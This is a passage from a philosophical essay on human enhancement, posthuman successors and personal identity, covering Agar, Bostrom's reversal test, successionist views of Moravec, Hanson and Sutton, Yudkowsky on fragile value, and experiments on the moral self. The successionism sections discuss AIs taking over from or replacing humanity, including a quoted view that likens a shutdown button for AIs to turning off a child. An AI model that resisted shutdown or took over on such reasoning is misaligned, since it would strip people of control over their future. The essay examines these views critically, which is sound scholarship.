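Bostrom has replied that a person whose parents selected her genes has as much choice as one who got them by chance, and more if the genes give her better health or more talents. Parents already shape their children by choosing a partner, timing a pregnancy, eating well and bringing the children up. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) ask critics who think more parental influence would be bad whether less would be good. They note that the philosopher Michael Sandel, who wants parents to stay open to "the unbidden", seems to think so, which makes his view consistent. Habermas could say that he objects to the kind of influence,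 not the amount, because a child can challenge her upbringing in a way that she can't challenge her genome.

### Agar and values relative to a species

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, concedes more to transhumanists than the others do. He accepts that posthumans would have moral status and that their lives might go very well by their own standards. He approves of moderate enhancement, which improves our abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans, but rejects radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond that. In *Humanity's End* (2010), his benchmarks for what is now possible are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and the life span of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who lived to 122.

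The philosopher John Danaher reconstructs Agar's argument in *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), roughly as follows.

1. We should pursue policies that promote or honor our values, and avoid policies that may fail to.
2. Experiences and ways of life that members of one species properly value may lack value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who are not human.
4. So it may create beings whose experiences and ways of life lack value for us.
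5. So we should not pursue it.

Danaher, who supplied the opening premise himself, points out that Agar needs a precautionary principle to get from "may" to "should not". Such principles hold that a small chance of a terrible outcome can be enough reason to hold back. Versions differ in how bad the outcome has to be, how strong the evidence has to be and how drastic the remedy is, and Danaher thinks Agar has to say which he means. A precautionary principle could also require us to avoid a permanent ban on radical enhancement, because such a ban would be what Bostrom calls a crunch.

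Agar illustrates his view with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with "pod people". According to a review of Agar's later work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the victims keep all their memories but take on the aliens' values. Davies describes pod people as free of troublesome emotions, satisfied with their condition and wanting above all to convert everyone else. Agar claims that it would be a mistake for a human to become a pod person, even though the human would be glad of it afterwards, but he doesn't claim that being one is objectively bad. If he is right, the contentment of posthumans would not show that we had lost nothing.

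Agar thinks radical enhancement would make us lose some particular goods. Some are internal to an activity, such as the satisfactions that chess now gives to a human mind. A player with a vastly improved brain would win more prizes but might lose those satisfactions. Spectators would lose something too, because we enjoy watching great players and athletes partly by imagining ourselves in their place, and we couldn't do that with a posthuman.

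Close relationships are Agar's other main example. If only one member of a couple undergoes radical cognitive enhancement, that person may come to find their shared interests childish, and the two may no longer be able to love each other as equals. If both undergo it, he expects their interests to diverge. Each might later find a better match, but few people who love their partners would see this as a good reason to undergo enhancement.

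*Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an essay in *The New Atlantis* mainly about machine successors, goes further in tying our goods to our nature. It argues that love, curiosity and benevolence are human characteristics, so we can't count on finding them in whatever comes after us: "Once humanity is overcome, all bets are off." This is a fair warning against imagining posthumans as nicer versions of ourselves. But if we know so little about them, we also can't be confident that they would lack love.

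### Bostrom on values we cannot yet appreciate

Bostrom's main reply to this view is that our own values may already give us reason to go beyond human nature. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the ways of living open to humans as a tiny part of a much larger range of possible ones. Chimpanzees can't understand human philosophy or the subtleties of human friendship, and there may be ways of thinking and relating that we are equally unable to imagine. If Beethoven and Goethe had stayed healthy until now, they might have become grumps who talked only about their youth, but they might also have reached a maturity we have never seen. Bostrom thinks the serious possibility that some of these unknown ways of living are very valuable is a reason to explore them.

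He borrows a theory from the philosopher David Lewis to show that such things could be valuable to us. On this theory, something is a value for you if you would want to want it after becoming perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible. It could still be a value for you because of your present dispositions, even if you have never heard of it or lack the senses to experience it.

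In *Humanity's End*, Agar replies that Bostrom has idealized the wrong person. Whether driving home drunk fits a drinker's values depends on what she would want if she were sober and well informed, not on what a posthuman would want, even if a posthuman could drive well after a few drinks. Agar made a similar point in 2007, when he said that a dog's better sense of smell gives us no reason to adopt the dog's values.

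In one of the two letters in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007), Bostrom replies that he is asking us to examine the values we have, not to defer to posthumans, who might be mistaken or corrupt. Agar himself wants to eliminate horrible diseases, and Bostrom sees no reason why cancer should become acceptable once someone turns seventy. He writes that life expectancy would rise to about a thousand years if all lethal diseases disappeared and other causes of death stayed the same.

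This argument is more persuasive than the appeal to unknown values, since nearly everyone already wants to avoid cancer. Kass could still answer that wanting to escape each disease as it comes is different from wanting to live a thousand years, and that such a life might lack a shape we would recognize as good.

### The reversal test applied to the human life span

Bostrom and Ord suspect that many objections to enhancement come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is how things already are. In one experiment they cite, researchers randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a bar of chocolate, then offered to swap. About 90 percent kept what they had.

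Their reversal test applies to anything we could increase or decrease. If someone thinks increasing it would be bad overall, we ask whether decreasing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they have to explain why the present level is better than the levels just above and below it. Most points on a curve are not peaks, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were one. People who can't give such an explanation are probably showing status quo bias.

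The President's Council came close to applying this test to itself. In *Beyond Therapy*, the council worried that much longer lives might be worth less. Life expectancy in the United States had risen by thirty years in a century, and the council wondered whether we had already gone too far. It then said that it wouldn't want shorter lives, but that it didn't consider the present average ideal.

Write $G(L)$ for how good things are overall when people typically live $L$ healthy years, and suppose that $L$ is now 80. If a slightly shorter and a slightly longer life would both be worse, then

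$$G(79) < G(80) > G(81)$$

and 80 is a peak. The council might explain this by saying that evolution settled on the right number. But our life span evolved among the dangers of the Pleistocene, and evolution selects for reproduction, which is not the same as a good life. Or the council could say that 80 is fine, 160 would be too long and the peak is somewhere between them. That is perfectly coherent, but it commits the council to wanting somewhat longer lives.

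Bostrom and Ord accept that it is still sometimes reasonable to oppose a change because the transition would be costly or risky. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would leave us with clothes and doorways that were too small. They add a double reversal test to account for such costs. Suppose that a pollutant is about to shorten our lives from 80 years to 70, and a treatment that permanently slows aging would keep them at 80. Most of us would take it. Decades later the pollutant disappears, and people can now expect to live to 90. If they shouldn't take up heavy smoking to get back to 80, it seems that the treatment would have been good even without the pollutant.

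Smoking also causes illness, so a fairer version would offer a harmless pill that restores the old life span. Few people seem likely to take it.

Agar's view holds up well against the simple test. He welcomes moderate enhancement, so he isn't claiming that our present abilities are exactly right. He objects only to very large changes, and Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for those, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum.

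Agar also replies that we have been human for much longer than the students had owned their mugs, and that our attachment may make it rational to prefer being human to an objectively superior condition. Bostrom and Ord accept that attachment to a mug may not be irrational, but they don't think it should decide an ethical question, which requires judging the outcome rather than reporting what one likes. Agar's argument seems to give a person a good reason to decline radical enhancement, but no reason to think a posthuman world would be worse, since posthumans who had never been human would have no human attachments to lose.

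Davies weakens even the personal reason. He thinks the attachments that matter belong to individuals, not to the species. A young radical may dread becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father, even though she would still be human. Someone tormented by his emotions might lose little by becoming a pod person. Davies concludes that Agar's worry should give many of us, but not everyone, pause about radical cognitive enhancement, and that it doesn't apply to longer lives.

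The double test is a stronger objection to Agar when it is repeated, as Bostrom and Ord do with intelligence. If eight pollutants come and go, and each leaves behind a treatment that adds ten years of life, people end up living to 160, well past Calment's 122. It doesn't seem right at any stage to refuse the treatment or undo its effects, yet the series leads from moderate to radical enhancement. Agar could reply that the people at the end are judging by altered values, as contented pod people do. That reply is reasonable for the whole series, but much less so for a single step, which would hardly change anyone's values.

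Agar might not want to resist the series if it took long enough. At the end of *Humanity's End*, he accepts that slow change over many generations could produce descendants too different from us to count as human, without cutting people off from their children, their fellow citizens or their own past. On this view, a happy posthuman world could be a terrible loss for the people who lived through the change if it arrived in a generation, but might be no loss to anyone if it arrived a hundred thousand years from now.

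## The view that worthy successors would be no loss

Agar could accept very different descendants if the change were gradual enough. Other writers think it could be acceptable, or even splendid, for machines to replace us within a few generations, much as children replace their parents.

The comparison with children has some force. Everyone who was alive in 1850 is now dead, and the billions of people who replaced them inherited their houses and languages but mostly don't live as they advised. We can be sorry that particular people died, but hardly anyone thinks it was a catastrophe that one population replaced another. We can extend this thought from generations to species.

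1. Human lives are valuable because of what they contain, such as consciousness, love and understanding.
2. Beings of another kind could have all these things, perhaps in greater measure than we do.
3. Flesh and human DNA matter only because they make these things possible.
4. So a world in which such beings had replaced us need not be worse than ours, and it could be better.

Bostrom could accept most of this. Opponents of the view have to say where it goes wrong. A reader commenting on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, an essay critical of it, thinks they face a dilemma. If they can say what makes humans valuable, something else might have more of it, and replacing us might be best. If they can't, our claim to the future seems to rest on the power we happen to have, and a more powerful successor would have a better claim.

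One reply to this view is that I can value a friend for her wit and kindness without agreeing to swap her for a wittier and kinder stranger. This is Cohen's point about cherishing what already exists. But it supports protecting the people who exist now much more strongly than protecting the humans of the year 3000, whom nobody has met and who may never be born.

### Descendants without human DNA

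Writers who welcome successors disagree about what would make a successor worthy. Some ask mainly for continuity with us. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described in his book *Mind Children* (1988) a "postbiological" future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He denied that this would be oblivion. He wrote that machines still needed the care a newborn needs, but that they would be as complex as we are within a century and would eventually go beyond everything we know. He was just as cheerful in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, saying that people can change themselves and can also "build new children who are properly suited for the new conditions".

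Hanson, the economist who defended the lives of emulated workers, took up the phrase in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, an essay for Quillette (2023). He wants us to free our artificial descendants to choose what they will become. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he explains why he calls them descendants. He says evolved creatures are reliably wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and indulgent toward their descendants, even very different ones. Because future AIs do not live alongside us now, he thinks we should react to them as we do to descendants.

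Hanson insists that he means it literally when he calls AIs our descendants, though many people answer that this is only a metaphor, since AIs have no DNA. As he states the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is something that an earlier thing caused, that resembles it, and that tends to cause more things of the same sort. DNA is one way for this to happen and culture is another, so a teacher whose students pick up her habits has descendants in this sense even if she has no children.

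By this definition, someone who kicks a pebble into other pebbles has descendants too. Hanson accepts this but thinks such descendants are worth very little, because they share few features with the person who kicked and soon stop rolling. He says the descendants most worth indulging are those that

- inherit more of our features;
- most need our support;
- do the least harm to our other descendants;
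- seem likely to reproduce and spread in many different circumstances.

He expects advanced AIs to do well by these standards because they are already inheriting almost everything in our culture that they can.

The condition about harm is stricter than it looks because our human grandchildren are also our descendants. Machines that killed them or left them with nothing to live on would do badly by Hanson's standard.

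A more basic problem is why anyone should care about descendants in the technical sense. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a blog post that disputes Hanson's view, quotes him as saying that it would be "a huge evolutionary mistake" to fight our descendants because they are strange. But an evolutionary mistake, such as choosing not to donate sperm, need not be a moral one. One of Hanson's readers objects that instinct and tradition have taught us to care about human descendants, and that we won't come to care about AIs just because the word "descendants" can cover them too. I think this objection succeeds against the evolutionary argument, at least if Hanson means the argument to show that we ought to welcome AI successors.

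*Why I am not a successionist* gives another argument against the comparison with ancestry. It contrasts the evolution of humans from chimp-like ancestors with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. The author doesn't think the llamas' goodness makes them the chimps' descendants, or makes this an outcome the chimps should choose. Hanson could reply that AIs would be more like llamas that had grown up on chimp stories and jokes. The strength of that reply depends on how much of what we value about ourselves we pass on through culture.

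Hanson also has a moral argument that doesn't depend on evolution. In a 2016 discussion on Econlib, an economics site, he told someone horrified by uploads replacing humans that this horror made sense only to people who think nothing matters unless it is made of the right atoms. He called this "a bizarrely numerological moral theory". That is a fair reply to anyone who objects to silicon as such, but it doesn't settle what else a successor should have.

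### Sutton and the next stage of the universe

Richard Sutton seems to require little more than intelligence of a worthy successor. He is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, and in 2025 he received the Turing Award, the highest in his field. That year, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he argued in four steps that succession is inevitable.

1. No government or organization speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
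2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

The successors might be AIs or AI-augmented humans. Patel accepted all four steps, but they concern what will happen, and Sutton himself acknowledges that some possible outcomes are bad.

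Sutton's reason for being glad comes from the history of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Animals and plants are replicators, which means they can copy themselves without understanding how they work. We can have intelligent children, for instance, without knowing what intelligence is. Now we are starting to design intelligent things, which will be able to design others. Sutton calls this one of the four great stages of the universe and thinks we should be proud of it. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) describes a talk in which he also presented AI as the inevitable next step in the universe's evolution.

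It doesn't follow that the latest stage is the best one. The unfeeling society described earlier would also belong to the age of design, and very clever unconscious machines might design everything in it. Bostrom calls it Panglossian to infer that the next stage will be good because the last few were. Google co-founder Larry Page seems to have made the same inference at a birthday party in 2015. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that the physicist Max Tegmark remembers him arguing that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Even if evolution showed that the step is natural, we would still have to find out whether it is desirable.

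Sutton said we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements or to be horrified by them. Patel replied that kinship doesn't settle much, since Nazis were human too, and we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we learned they would be Nazis. Sutton answered that he finds the present state of the world pretty bad, so he is open to change. Patel pointed out that a Russian in the 1900s who was sick of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer.

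Sutton wants the change to be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people who don't want successors would get them anyway. He also thinks we should work toward our own local goals, since it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go our way. But a laboratory that builds a superintelligence affects everyone else's future far more than someone who only has opinions about it.

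### Successors who must be conscious

Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, popularized the phrase "worthy successor". He thinks the purpose of advanced AI should be to create one, and he told the *Wall Street Journal* that opposable thumbs would not be the "eternal locus of all moral value". His main criteria for a worthy successor are consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, a capacity to keep developing new powers and new ways of being. The unfeeling society fails the first criterion. A machine that enjoyed one pleasure forever would meet it but fail the second, because it would never develop into anything else.

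Faggella has asked many researchers and philosophers what they would want from a successor. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith told him in an interview that he would want a wiser civilization. Carlsmith treats AI as a set of tools that might help people think more clearly and find out what is actually good. On this view, our civilization's successor could still include us, unlike Moravec's children, who would take our place.

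In *Should The Future Be Human?*, psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were conscious, were clearly distinct individuals, and had things like art, philosophy and curiosity. Millions of copies of a system already run at once, but he isn't sure whether they would work together like a nation or like a hive mind. He expects some kinds of inquiry to survive under almost any goal. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics to build better paperclip machines, though it would have no such reason to write songs.

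These conditions make the position less exciting but much easier to defend. Alexander's test would rule out the future Bostrom fears, but Sutton's alone might not.

### The argument from value drift

People who reject all these successors may be relying on their alarm, which Hanson thinks he can explain away. In conversations that game designer Frank Lantz discusses in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson treats the fear of AI as one case of a general fear of the future and of changing values. Lantz finds this reframing "extremely compelling", even if one doesn't accept every step.

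Values have changed before. Suppose a devout villager from 1300 could visit a European city today. She would see half-empty churches, banks that lend at interest, unmarried couples who live together and old people who live far from their children. She might admire the medicine and still conclude that her descendants had lost what mattered most. We don't usually think her reaction would show that our lives are worthless. If that is right, our own alarm about the people or machines of the year 3000 may prove just as little about them, and perhaps we feel it only because we live earlier.

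This is a good reason to distrust a feeling of horror without further argument, but not to expect that things will go well, because our satisfaction with the present is no better as evidence than the villager's dismay. Value drift is a change in what people care about without anyone deciding that the new values are better. People living after such a change will tend to approve of the result whatever it is, as Agar's contented pod people do. If slavery had spread everywhere and lasted, slaveholders today might look back on the abolitionists as people who couldn't adapt.

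Like the people whose city shocked her, the villager got bored, loved her children and hated pain. All the drift in our history has taken place among beings with human brains, so it is weak evidence about drift among minds that might lack boredom, love or pain.

### Whether reflection can tell progress from drift

Most of us think the abolition of slavery was more than a drift in values. One explanation is that slaveholders could have come to accept abolition by thinking harder about what they already believed. Many of them believed in treating others as they would wish to be treated, and they excused slavery with falsehoods about the people they enslaved. On this account, a change is moral progress if the people who lived before it would have endorsed it after learning the facts and reflecting carefully. Lewis's theory of value, which Bostrom borrowed, relies on a similar idea.

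The unfeeling society clearly fails the test, since the more vividly we imagine it, the less most of us want it. The test is harder to apply to the villager. She might well come to approve of literacy and interest on loans, but she could reflect for years and still be appalled by the churches, unless she also lost her faith. If she did lose it, we would have to decide whether she had learned something or her values had only drifted. There is also a risk that we run the test in our heads and imagine that everyone who reflects ends up agreeing with us.

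Two equally careful people might even reach different conclusions because they heard the same arguments in a different order. So the test probably can't classify every past change in values as progress or drift, and some changes we are proud of might fail it. But it is still useful if it can separate abolition from a change that nobody would endorse on reflection, because then Hanson can't treat all changes in values alike.

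None of this rules out worthy successors. In an essay, Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers the worry that AIs in pursuit of the good might create something alien to human values. It offers the reply that, on many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is what we would want after ideal reflection. If so, AIs that pursued it would be doing what we would ask of them if we were wiser. Forethought also argues that values will shift dramatically over long periods anyway, so an alien future isn't a drawback specific to handing things over to AIs. This second reply is weaker, because even if values will change whatever we do, we still have reason to care how they change.

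A practical version of the idea is to raise AIs as good parents raise children. Patel suggested to Sutton that we should teach AIs to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, rather than plan out what they will do. When Sutton asked whether there were universal values we could all agree on, Patel said he didn't think so, but that this doesn't stop us from giving our children a good education. The philosopher William MacAskill of Forethought takes a similar view in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He wants AIs to have prosocial drives without promoting one moral view, and thinks they could help people reflect on their own values.

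### Why value may be fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, says in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that he would be happy with a galaxy full of beings who looked nothing like him and whose lives he could never understand. He thinks the future will look like that if things go right. But he claims that the future will be nearly worthless unless the goals that steer it come from human morality through what he calls "detailed reliable inheritance".

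To show how little might have to go wrong, Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all of our values and lack only one.

- A mind without boredom finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that wants our favorite feelings, but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither.
- A mind that doesn't value experience makes real discoveries, but no one is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he isn't sure that such a mind is possible.

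Yudkowsky argues that curiosity stops being useful once an agent has learned enough. He is answering the optimistic view that boredom would survive because curiosity is useful to almost any agent. Suppose an agent that cares only about good dinners will eat a million of them in a town with a thousand restaurants. Trying each place a few times is useful, but after several thousand dinners the agent knows which is best and can eat there for the other 990,000 or so. Humans want novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky thinks is an accident of our evolution that most possible minds would not share.

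Not everyone will find all three futures worthless. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good should welcome an excellent experience that never ends. But most of us would find at least one of the futures hard to accept, and one is enough to show that value can depend heavily on a single ingredient.

Yudkowsky also answers people who think it is provincial to favor human values. To call a change an improvement, we need a standard, and he says that this standard exists only in our brains. Even the wish for a wonderful and mysterious future is a human wish, and a machine that maximizes paperclips doesn't have it. He argues that if we give up control of the future, nothing else will steer it toward what we wish for.

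Hanson and Yudkowsky both want our successors to inherit a great deal from us. Hanson thinks AIs are already doing so through our culture, while Yudkowsky thinks the part that matters could be left out unless the inheritance is detailed and reliable. Experience could in principle settle some of this disagreement. But a machine could learn to write perfect complaints about boredom without ever being bored, so knowing our culture wouldn't be enough to show that it shared our values.

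Hanson also accuses people who worry about AI of treating it as an alien "other". Carlsmith takes part of this accusation seriously in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*. He observes that in Yudkowsky's story both the humans and the AIs want to control the universe, and that our civilization has good reasons to be wary of anyone who does. A person can agree with Yudkowsky that value is fragile and still not want any one group to control the future.

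### Ten half-realized values

*Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series by MacAskill and his co-authors at Forethought, argues that a very good future is a narrow target. A simplified example shows how this could be true even if nothing goes terribly wrong.

Suppose that the value of a future depends on ten components, such as consciousness, freedom, love and variety. Let $v_i$ be the degree to which a future realizes component $i$, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. If value adds up, the future achieves

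$$V = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_{10}}{10}$$

of the best possible value. If value multiplies, it achieves

$$V = v_1 \times v_2 \times \dots \times v_{10}.$$

A future that realizes half of each component scores 50 percent on the first formula and $(1/2)^{10} = 1/1024$, or about 0.1 percent, on the second.

| What the future realizes | If value adds up | If value multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| Every component at 99% | 99% | 90% |
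| Every component at 90% | 90% | 35% |
| Every component at 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Nine components in full, one not at all | 90% | 0% |

The last row is a numerical example of Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. The row for 90 percent may be more worrying, because a civilization could do very well by all its own standards and still miss almost two thirds of what was possible.

Neither multiplying nor adding seems right for every component. Without consciousness, the other nine may be worth nothing, which suggests multiplying by it. A world without humor would be worse than ours but surely not worthless, so humor seems like something to add. If we multiply consciousness by the average of the other nine, a future without consciousness scores 0 percent, while a fully conscious one that lacks only humor scores 89 percent. How much value a future loses then depends on which components it lacks.

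Multiplication also doesn't favor humans over their successors. Suppose that a future under human control would realize each component at 60 percent, and one under AI control at 50 percent. If value multiplies, the human future is worth about 0.6 percent of the best one, roughly six times as much as the AI future. But if we swap the two figures, the AI future is six times as good. Fragility therefore makes it more important who does better, but it isn't evidence about who will. According to the Forethought essay on handing over to AIs, the future is likely to fall far short of the best in any case, so a handover only has to be better than the alternative.

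The list of components is also limited by who chose it. If we list ten human values, successors get no credit for an eleventh that we have never thought of, though we can hardly give credit for a value we can't name.

### The charge of pro-extinctionism

Torres regards the hope for successors as a form of pro-extinctionism. If successors completely replaced us, that would be a terminal extinction however good they were, so someone who wants this wants our species to die out, even if they call it progress or the next stage of evolution.

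Some of the successors' admirers have made this charge easy to believe. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* (2025) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article whose author asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". But murder is wrong because of what it does to the victim, whether or not human DNA is sacred. In the same article, Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Most parents wouldn't, but they would want someone to stop their child from killing people.

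The usual answer to Torres is that we can welcome successors without wanting anyone to die. Parents hope their children will outlive them, but they don't wish to die. When someone accused Hanson of indifference, he replied that an event that lowered the total value of the future universe from 5.0 to 4.9 would be a huge harm if that total was huge. The Forethought essay suggests a deal in which present values would govern the region of space around us, while distant regions would go to whatever produced the most value. Such a deal would allow for successors without extinction of any kind.

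This answer works for people who would share the future with successors, and for those who would accept a replacement only if everyone involved had freely chosen it. It doesn't work for Moravec's scenario, in which successors usurp humanity. Torres is right that anyone who hopes for a future without humans hopes for terminal extinction. But such a person might oppose all killing and expect the last humans to upload themselves or decide not to have children. The term "pro-extinctionism" covers both this person and someone who would accept a massacre.

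The peaceful version depends on real consent. The llamas in the story killed no one, but the chimps had no say in whether there would be any more chimps.

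## When the transformation of a mind amounts to its death

The gentlest way for posthumans to replace humans would be for humans to become them. Suppose a schoolteacher named Ruth uploads herself at seventy and then improves her new mind in a hundred small steps, agreeing to each one, until she is far cleverer than any human. If the last version of her has no interest in her friends and remembers none of her pupils, it may be fair to say that Ruth is gone, even though nothing killed her.

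### Parfit on what matters in survival

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known account of such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He thought a person's survival over time consists only of ordinary physical and psychological facts, with no soul or other deep fact behind them. His account relies mainly on two psychological relations.

Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a person at one time and a person at another. Ruth has such a link to her younger self when she remembers an old experience, carries out an old intention or keeps an old trait. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit calls it strong when there are at least half as many links as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. A woman of ninety may remember nothing about being six, but she is continuous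 with the child she was because each day of her life was strongly connected to the next.

The two relations come apart in Ruth's case. Suppose each step keeps 95 percent of whatever links remain to the original Ruth. After $n$ steps, the share that remains is

$$0.95^n$$

It falls below half at the fourteenth step, and after a hundred steps it is about 0.6 percent. Each version of Ruth is strongly connected to the one before, so continuity never breaks, but almost nothing connects the last version to the first.

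Parfit thought that once we know all the facts about memories, traits and so on, there is nothing further to discover about whether the last version is really Ruth. On his view, "Ruth survived" and "someone slowly replaced Ruth" describe the same history.

Parfit also argued that identity isn't what matters in survival. In his best-known example, surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a different body, but copying an upload makes the same point. Suppose Ruth is an upload, and a computer makes two copies of her and deletes the original. Both copies remember her life and want what she wanted. They can't both be Ruth, because they are two people, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. So it seems that Ruth no longer exists. But if the computer had made only one copy, many of us would say that she had survived, and it is hard to believe that making a second copy turns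 survival into death. Parfit concluded that we should care about the psychological relations themselves, whether or not they amount to identity.

If he is right, Ruth has no date of death. By the end, most of what matters in her survival is gone, but she lost it gradually, as an emigrant may lose her first language.

We can't tell whether Ruth has died morally by counting links, though, because a count treats all links alike. She could lose thousands of memories of bus timetables without losing anything that made her life valuable, or keep nearly every link and lose only her concern for other people.

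### The nobleman who feared his older self

Parfit himself described someone who thought his ideals mattered more to his survival than his other psychological links. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in a few years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

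In middle age he asks her to revoke it. She may feel that she can't, because only the young man could release her from the promise, and he is no longer there. Parfit thought we could make sense of this by describing a person as a series of successive selves. The older man has the same body, the same marriage and most of the same memories as the young man, so any simple count of the links between them would be high.

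But the older man might say that he has learned how estates work, that his plan would have ruined the peasants, and that he has simply grown up. Whether we side with him or his wife will depend partly on what we think of the ideals.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asks readers to give up some very natural beliefs. *reasons for persons*, a blog post that mostly agrees with him, points out that he thinks most people are very wrong about something very familiar to them. Psychologists have since studied what people think about such changes, and many people seem to think like the nobleman's wife.

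### Experiments on moral traits

The psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols have done the most influential of this work. Their paper *The essential moral self* (2014) reported five online experiments with American participants. In one, surgeons replace the parts of a man's brain that were damaged in a car accident. Some participants read that the man, Jim, then thinks and acts as before. Others read that he has lost one of four things: his ability to recognize objects, his memories, all his desires or his moral conscience. Participants rated how far they disagreed that the patient was still Jim. The other experiments used different stories but had much the same result.

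| Story and measure | Participants | Moral traits | Next highest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain surgery removes a faculty (disagreement that he is still Jim, 1 to 7) | 148 | 4.8 | 3.7 (memories and desires, tied) |
| A pill removes a trait (change in the person, 0 to 100) | 209 | 60.7 | 51.8 (personality) |
| A soul moves to a new body (agreement that the trait goes with it, 1 to 7) | 318 | 4.7 | 4.2 (memories) |
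| Someone is reincarnated (how often participants chose the trait as the survivor) | 118 | 58.5% to 89.0% | 5.9% to 46.6% (personality) |
| An old friend has aged forty years (change in his true self, 0 to 100) | 79 | 62.3 | 45.3 (personality) |

When Jim's mind was unchanged, the average in the first experiment was 2.3. Memory seemed to matter largely because of its connection with other people. In the second experiment, participants thought someone who could no longer recognize loved ones would be 69 percent changed, but only 19 percent changed if the people they couldn't recognize were celebrities, although the deficits are of the same kind. They also thought a pill that cured nearsightedness would change a person more than one that made her forget how to ride a bicycle. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work,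 which succeeded.

These cases were all imaginary. To study real ones, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) recruited 248 people, mostly relatives of patients, through online support groups for three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behavior, making people dishonest or indifferent to others. Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly attacks movement and served as a comparison. About three quarters of the participants described a spouse or partner, and most saw the patient every day.

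Participants rated the patient's symptoms and how much each of 64 traits had changed since the disease began. The analysis compared the fifteen traits most related to morality, such as honesty and compassion, with the fifteen least related, such as humor and curiosity. They also answered four questions about identity, including whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger.

| Disease | Patients | Still the same person underneath (1 to 5) | Seems like a stranger (1 to 4) |
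|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | 58 | 4.22 | 1.41 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 114 | 3.37 | 2.02 |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 76 | 2.99 | 2.30 |

The three diseases interfered about equally with daily life, so overall severity doesn't explain the pattern. In a statistical model of all three groups together, moral change was the strongest predictor of perceived identity change, with a standardized coefficient of 0.73. The coefficient for language loss was 0.15, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

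The finding about memory is a little less secure than it looks. Among the Alzheimer's families alone, the estimated effect of memory loss was more than half as large as that of moral change. It wasn't statistically significant, but the study had only 114 patients, so memory may matter too. Each patient was also rated by just one person, so a wife who felt estranged from her husband might have rated him as both less honest and less himself. Even so, families who had lived with these diseases for years gave answers strikingly similar to those of strangers reading about Jim.

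### What such judgments can show

None of this proves that a person who loses their conscience has stopped existing. Strohminger and Nichols presented their experiments as an account of what people believe about identity, not as a theory of what identity is. Participants also may not have been thinking of identity in the philosopher's sense. If a friend comes back from a year abroad and we say she isn't the same person, we mean that she has changed, not that someone else has taken her place.

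The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued in 2018 that the experiments had measured similarity. De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018) replied in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity* that similarity can't fully explain the results, because the direction of the change matters. People tend to say that a kind man who becomes cruel is gone, but that a cruel man who becomes kind has found himself, even though the two changes are equally large. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self* records a successful replication of a related finding, that people see moral improvement as closer to someone's true self than moral decline, though the effect was smaller than in the original.

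Starmans and Bloom accepted the asymmetry but denied that it concerned anyone's existence. In *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, they asked whether readers had ever known someone who went from good to bad, and whether that person had then disappeared.

Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, found a neat way to test this. They told 301 people a story about a railroad worker whose brain injury makes him either crueler or kinder. As in earlier research, participants were readier to agree that he had become a different person if he became crueler. But when the researchers simply asked how many people the story described, leaving out the doctors and two commentators, 92 percent counted one person in the cruel version and 93 percent in the kind version. (They excluded 33 participants who counted three or more.)

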